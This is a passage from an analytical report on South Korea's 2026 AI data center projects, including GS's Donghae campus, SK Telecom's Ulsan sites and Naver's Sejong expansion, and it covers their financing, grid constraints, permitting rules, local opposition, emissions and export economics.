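SK hynix doesn't expect the change to hurt its business much, because each chip in the next generation will hold more. If a layer held 3 gigabytes in HBM4 and 4 gigabytes in HBM4E, going from 12 layers to 8 would reduce a stack's capacity by only 11 percent, from 36 gigabytes to 32. But the stack would use a third fewer chips, and customers who have redesigned their products and software around smaller stacks might not go back to larger ones when memory gets cheaper.

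Investors seemed unsure which case to believe. SK hynix's shares rose nearly 11 percent on the day of its October results. Yet the company said its share price didn't reflect its earnings, and it had stopped considering a stock market listing for Solidigm, its US data storage subsidiary, partly because chip stocks had fallen.

SK hynix is preparing for both outcomes. It is constructing the buildings at Yongin and M17 earlier than planned, but will open their cleanrooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires. Equipment usually accounts for most of a memory plant's cost, so constructing the buildings early is a fairly cheap way to prepare for more orders. If the orders don't come, SK hynix can leave some of the space empty.

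## Data center construction, financing and electricity, August to December 2026

The first gigawatt-scale data center to enter construction in South Korea was GS Group's in Donghae, a city on the east coast. President Lee attended the groundbreaking on November 28, 2026. The project belongs to the June investment plan and was not among those announced in San Francisco. GS was not a party to the July agreements.

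### GS Group's data center in Donghae

GS plans a 2.4-gigawatt campus in two equal phases. The first phase consists of 700 megawatts in an industrial complex and 500 megawatts on additional land. It will cost 15 trillion won, according to *GS, 30조원 AI 인프라 사업 본궤도⋯허태수 "글로벌 허브 도약 출발점"* (장, 2026). Buildings, power and cooling for both phases would cost 30 trillion won, and GPUs, memory and other equipment could raise the total to 120 trillion won (about $90 billion). That is 50 trillion won per gigawatt, well below SK Telecom's estimate of 70 trillion, so GS may be assuming cheaper equipment.

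GS has started with only a 100-megawatt section, which already had its building and power permits, according to a Korean report relayed in Voltgrid News' *GS Breaks Ground on 1.2 GW Donghae AI Data Center* (2026). GS expects to finish this section in the second quarter of 2028, the rest of the first phase in 2029 and the second phase in 2030. The schedule slipped by about a year before construction began. In July, the first phase was due in 2028 and the second in 2029, according to w.media's *Gangwon and GS sign agreement for 2.4 GW AI data center campus* (2026).

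GS had not named a tenant by the ceremony. Two days later, Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Reportedly in Talks to Anchor GS's 2.4 GW Donghae Data Center* (2026) relayed a Korea Economic Daily report that Anthropic was negotiating to become the main tenant. The talks had reached a letter of intent with exclusive negotiating rights, according to 윤 (2026), in *[특징주] GS, 앤트로픽 동해 AI 데이터센터 임차 협의에 6%↑*. Neither company has confirmed this. Exclusivity temporarily stops a party from negotiating with rivals but doesn't oblige anyone to sign a lease. GS is also looking for other large tenants, so any exclusive right probably covers only part of the campus.

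A lease would help GS pay for the site. GS hasn't named a lender or outside investor, though 윤 reports that it hopes to raise money through a joint venture. Cho Jung-hyun, an analyst at IBK Securities, expects an agreement with Anthropic to make the later sections easier to finance.

GS chose Donghae partly because the east coast has many power plants. An underground line will connect the site to the nearby Bukpyeong substation, which suggests that the site will draw on the national grid, but GS hasn't named a power plant or a supply contract. A GS subsidiary runs a coal plant in the same city with a capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, close to that of the first phase, but GS hasn't announced any link between the two.

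### SK Telecom's sites

SK Telecom's site in Ulsan is further along. The presidential office said on November 21 that it was 71 percent complete and would be the first of the megaproject data centers to open, at the end of 2027 (Sean, 2026, *Korea's 50 MW grid pass for AI data centres*). But SK and AWS launched the project in June 2025, more than a year before the summit. It costs 7 trillion won (김, 2026, *최태원, 울산 AI데이터센터·울산CLX 방문···"AX 혁신 이끌어야*).

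The site will have 103 megawatts in two buildings. The site manager told Lee that the first building would be connected to power in December 2026 and handed over to AWS in October 2027, and that the second would follow in January 2029. These dates are close to the original ones, so construction seems to be on time. The 71 percent figure may describe only the first building, since the second is still more than two years away.

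SK Telecom promised to open a site with Nvidia in 2027, but it is unclear whether that site is Ulsan. If so, the 2-gigawatt plan will start with a building already meant for AWS. A separate site would have to open in the last weeks of 2027 to meet its date without opening before Ulsan, and SK Telecom doesn't appear to have announced a location for one.

The larger plans for Ulsan depend on customers. SK chairman Chey Tae-won said in September that the expansion was nearing 900 megawatts and that talks with global technology companies were moving quickly (Lee, 2026, *SK chairman says Ulsan AI data center expansion nearing 900 megawatts*). He hoped to announce the plan soon. In late November, the expansion still had to compete with other large projects for grid capacity.

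SK Telecom has set up a subsidiary, SK Hyper, to secure land, build substations and power lines, and look for customers for a planned 15 GW of AI data centers, according to Telecompaper's *SK Telecom establishes AI data centre unit for planned 15 GW build-out*. Among the groups planning very large sites, only SK had issued corporate bonds for AI data centers by the third quarter, according to a report relayed by Sean.

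In November, SK Telecom signed a partnership with the equipment maker Hyosung Heavy Industries to secure parts for 345-kilovolt substations, according to Telecompaper's *SK Telecom and Hyosung Heavy Industries partner on GW-scale AI data centres*. The first Ulsan building connects at 154 kilovolts. Delivering a gigawatt at 345 kilovolts takes less than half the current needed at 154. Because the energy a wire loses as heat rises with the square of the current, the same wire would lose about a fifth as much.

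### The Anthropic and Naver projects

SK and Anthropic do not appear to have announced a site, permit or financing for their gigawatt-scale project. Anthropic's reported talks with GS could mean that it is comparing offers or wants capacity from both companies. Either is plausible for a company that had committed about $315 billion in 2026 to more than 6 gigawatts of infrastructure, mostly outside South Korea, according to Financial News' *Anthropic Signs 6.2 Trillion Won AIDC Deal* (2026). GS may be able to offer its first 100 megawatts in 2028, while SK Telecom planned to open most of its sites from 2029.

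Naver's Sejong expansion has the firmest financing of the July projects because Naver signed a contract with Brookfield in October. AAP's *NAVER Partners with Brookfield and NVIDIA to Expand Korea's National AI Factory* describes Brookfield as the exclusive capital partner, so this stage depends heavily on one investor. Naver is extending a working data center, which should be quicker than building on empty land. The first real test will be whether Naver delivers the initial 55 megawatts in 2027 as planned.

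| Project | Status in early December 2026 | Money | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS, Donghae | Construction started; 100 MW has permits | 15 trillion won planned for the first phase, with no named investors | 100 MW in the second quarter of 2028 |
| SK Telecom and AWS, Ulsan | Reported to be 71% complete | 7 trillion won | First building passes to AWS in October 2027 |
| SK Telecom and Nvidia | No separate site announced | No project total | First site in 2027 |
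| SK Telecom and Anthropic | No site announced | None announced | None |
| Naver, Sejong | Full financing contract signed | Up to $9 billion from Brookfield and $1 billion from Nvidia | 55 MW in 2027 |

The 100 megawatts in Donghae and the 103 in Ulsan make up about 2.4 percent of the 8.4 gigawatts in the government's first phase. Even with Naver's 200 megawatts, the share is below 5 percent. The whole phase now looks very unlikely to be completed in 2029.

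### How much electricity the data centers would need

South Korea's electricity demand peaked at about 97 gigawatts in August 2024. Five gigawatts of data centers would equal about 5 percent of that peak, and 18.4 gigawatts about 19 percent.

Their share of the electricity used over a year would be higher, because data centers full of expensive GPUs run day and night, while the country's demand falls at night and in mild weather and averages only 63 gigawatts.

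The announced capacities may also understate the load. GS's data center company says its figures are planning values and doesn't specify whether they refer to grid power or computing load. If they cover only the computing equipment, the sites will need more power for cooling and conversion losses. The table's last column assumes that total power is 1.4 times computing power, within the range of 1.3 to 1.5 that Sean uses for Ulsan.

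| Announced capacity | Share of 97 GW peak | Yearly use at full load | Share of yearly use | Grid load if the figure covers only computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GW | 5% | 44 TWh | 8% | 7 GW |
| 8.4 GW | 9% | 74 TWh | 13% | 12 GW |
| 18.4 GW | 19% | 161 TWh | 29% | 26 GW |

Sites seldom run at full load all year, so these are upper estimates for each definition. But the grid operator still has to prepare for full load, which may well come on a hot summer evening, after solar output has dropped.

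### Why power lines take so long

South Korea generates much of its electricity on the coasts. The east coast has large nuclear and coal plants, the southeast has more nuclear plants, and the west coast has many coal plants. The southwest has a lot of solar power. About half the population lives in the Seoul area, which uses far more electricity than it produces.

The power has to cross the country on high-voltage lines, and each new line affects dozens of communities that get little from it. The state utility, KEPCO, has to choose a route, negotiate with landowners and obtain local permits. One refusal can hold up the whole line. In 2024, the city of Hanam, east of Seoul, refused permits for a converter station at the end of a line from the east coast, and KEPCO appealed. A data center can be finished in two or three years, but a major line often takes a decade.

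The shortage is worst near Seoul. Sean cites climate ministry data on 736 data center projects that applied for a preliminary grid review between August 2024 and March 2026, 522 of them in the capital region. Reviewers found that the grid couldn't supply 279 of those 522, and only 10 passed the main review.

Building near power plants avoids some of this. East coast plants have had to hold back output because the lines to Seoul are full, and a data center in Donghae could use that spare electricity. But it could use only as much as the plants have to spare, and it would compete with Seoul for that power once new lines opened. In the southwest, a data center would also need storage or other power plants to run through the night.

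### What the government has changed

The main tool for steering data centers away from Seoul is the grid impact assessment, which large electricity users must pass before they get a power contract. Technical criteria, such as the local grid's spare capacity, count for 55 points, and non-technical criteria, such as the benefit to the regional economy, count for 45, according to 이 (2026), in *데이터센터 수도권 진입장벽 더 높인다*. The usual pass mark is 70. From November 16, data centers in the capital region need 75, including those with applications still pending. The industry objected that it was unfair to single out one kind of business.

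On November 20, the science ministry published draft rules for a special law on AI data centers that takes effect on March 10, 2027. The rules would make it easier to build outside the capital region, where data centers with power contracts for 50 megawatts or less would skip the grid assessment. Larger projects would still need it, but megaprojects would be assessed first, and those in special data center zones would skip the nontechnical part, Edaily's *AI데이터센터 전력평가 '급행열차' 탄다…GW급도 우선 처리* (2026) reports.

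The exemption does little for the projects in the national plan. The data centers outside the capital region that 이 lists for the assessment's trial period average about 110 megawatts, more than twice the limit. A company can't avoid the assessment by expanding a site in small sections, because the rules count the site's total contracted power after each expansion. The ministries considered a limit of 100 megawatts, but the climate ministry said even that would leave out most gigawatt-scale projects.

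Faster permitting could help more. A company could apply for several permits together, and the science ministry would have to finish the process within 30 days. Sean cites an industry estimate that delays cost 300 million won a day on a 1 trillion won data center. At that rate, a year's delay to the first phase in Donghae would cost about 1.6 trillion won. But a project given priority in the queue would still need grid capacity, and reviewers may find that there isn't enough.

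Companies can also hoard good sites by reserving them without building. Data centers accounted for 93 percent of the power requested in grid assessments, and an early draft of the rules had nothing to stop this hoarding, according to 최 (2026), in *AIDC '알박기' 막아야”…전력계통평가 신청 물량 93%가 데이터센터*. The November measures partly address the problem by barring companies from transferring their assessment results and requiring construction notices to give a start date within one year. The draft rules could still change, since the public can comment until December 30.

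The November measures changed permits and siting but not electricity prices. The law behind the grid assessment also allows prices to vary by region, so KEPCO could charge less near power plants. Lower prices would probably influence factories more than AI data centers, because a 20 percent discount on electricity would cut a data center's total yearly costs by only about 2 percent.

*AIDC 세액공제, 반도체 수준으로 높여야* (홍, 2026) reports industry calls for further help: tax credits as generous as those for chip plants, and support that also covers data centers whose owners rent space to others. It also reports a call for a grid code, which would set technical rules for connecting and operating large sites. Without one, a brief voltage drop could make a gigawatt data center switch to backup power all at once, leaving the grid with a gigawatt too much supply and possibly causing further disruption.

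### Local opposition

The clearest opposition has been in Seoul. The district of Yeongdeungpo has four data centers operating and nine more planned, at least one of them next to a school, according to the office of its legislator, Chae Hyun-il, quoted in *AIDC 특별법 시행 넉 달 전인데 '지자체장 허가' 개정안 추진?* (최, 2026). Chae and nine colleagues from the ruling party have proposed a bill that would require large AI data centers to get a separate permit from the local government. Officials would have to publish the plans, consult residents, and consider the effects on homes and schools.

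Companies replied that the permit could become another barrier while the government was trying to speed up construction. Chae's office said it didn't oppose fast construction but that crowded neighborhoods needed standards. Both points are reasonable, and the permit's effect would depend largely on the definition of "large", which the bill leaves to a later decree. A low threshold would cover the buildings in Yeongdeungpo, while a high one could exempt them but still require permits in places like Donghae.

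GS has tried to settle objections early. After consulting residents, it rerouted its underground power line around Donghae's traditional market. It also formed a council with the city to discuss jobs and monitor the site's effects on residents. GS expects the first phase to support about 1,000 jobs once it is running, including indirect ones, so most of the estimated 70,000 cumulative construction jobs would be temporary.

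### The climate effect

South Korea's electricity has recently produced about 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour on average. At that rate, data centers drawing 5 gigawatts all year would cause about 18 million tonnes of emissions. The full 18.4 gigawatts would cause about 64 million tonnes, or about a fifth of the roughly 290 million to 350 million tonnes that South Korea's 2035 climate target allows for the whole country. Actual emissions should be lower because the grid will probably be cleaner by then.

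Location also affects emissions. SK apparently chose Ulsan because a sister company, SK Gas, has a gas-fired power plant nearby, according to IEEE ComSoc's *SK Group and AWS to build Korea's largest AI data center*. The site could also use the cold from liquefied gas for cooling, which would save some electricity. In Donghae, using idle generation could mean burning more coal. A new data center in the southwest, which Lee argued for partly because of its renewable energy, would lower emissions only if it brought new clean power or used solar output that would otherwise be wasted.

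Hosting the computing in South Korea could lower global emissions if it would otherwise run in another country on a dirtier grid, as it might, especially when the customers are foreign. That wouldn't help South Korea meet its own target, because emissions from Korean power plants count toward the national total no matter who uses the computers.

### Computing as an export

The government hopes the data centers will earn export income from foreign customers. When an American company rents computers in Ulsan, its payments count as service exports. In Donghae, Lee said the project would be "a catalyst for attracting early investment from global companies", according to The Korea Times' *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead AI race at data center groundbreaking* (2026).

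Most of the possible tenants attended the summit or joined discussions around it. AWS is the most certain tenant, since the first Ulsan building is for its use. Anthropic may rent space in Donghae, space from SK Telecom, or both. *한국이 AI 데이터센터 명당?* (김, 2026) reports that OpenAI is in talks with Samsung and SK and that Microsoft is pursuing another data center in Busan, though it is not yet known when construction would start. Korean companies also need space, but not always where the government wants them to go. The cloud provider kt cloud, for example, took all 60 megawatts of a data center in Ansan, near Seoul.

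Anthropic agreed to pay the British company Nscale $45 billion to rent 460 megawatts of data center capacity for six years, or about $98 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic's commitments for 2026 as a whole average closer to $50 billion per gigawatt. The difference may arise because some contracts include the chips, while under others the tenant supplies its own.

South Korea would keep only part of what a tenant pays for computing. Suppose a tenant pays $60 billion over six years for a gigawatt of computing, chips included. If the Korean owner spends $35 billion on imported equipment and $4 billion on imported fuel, $21 billion remains for Korean builders, workers, lenders and profit. Some of the equipment money would return to SK hynix and Samsung for memory, although in a shortage they could have sold that memory anyway. If the tenant brings its own chips, the owner earns much less rent but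 takes less risk, because it doesn't have to buy GPUs that may soon be out of date.

Korea Pro's *South Korea seeks to turn AI data center investment into new export* (2026) notes that the Donghae project is advancing as Washington scrutinizes government support for exports. If South Korea grants the tax credits the industry wants, American officials could object to them as subsidies, even though American AI companies would be among the main beneficiaries.
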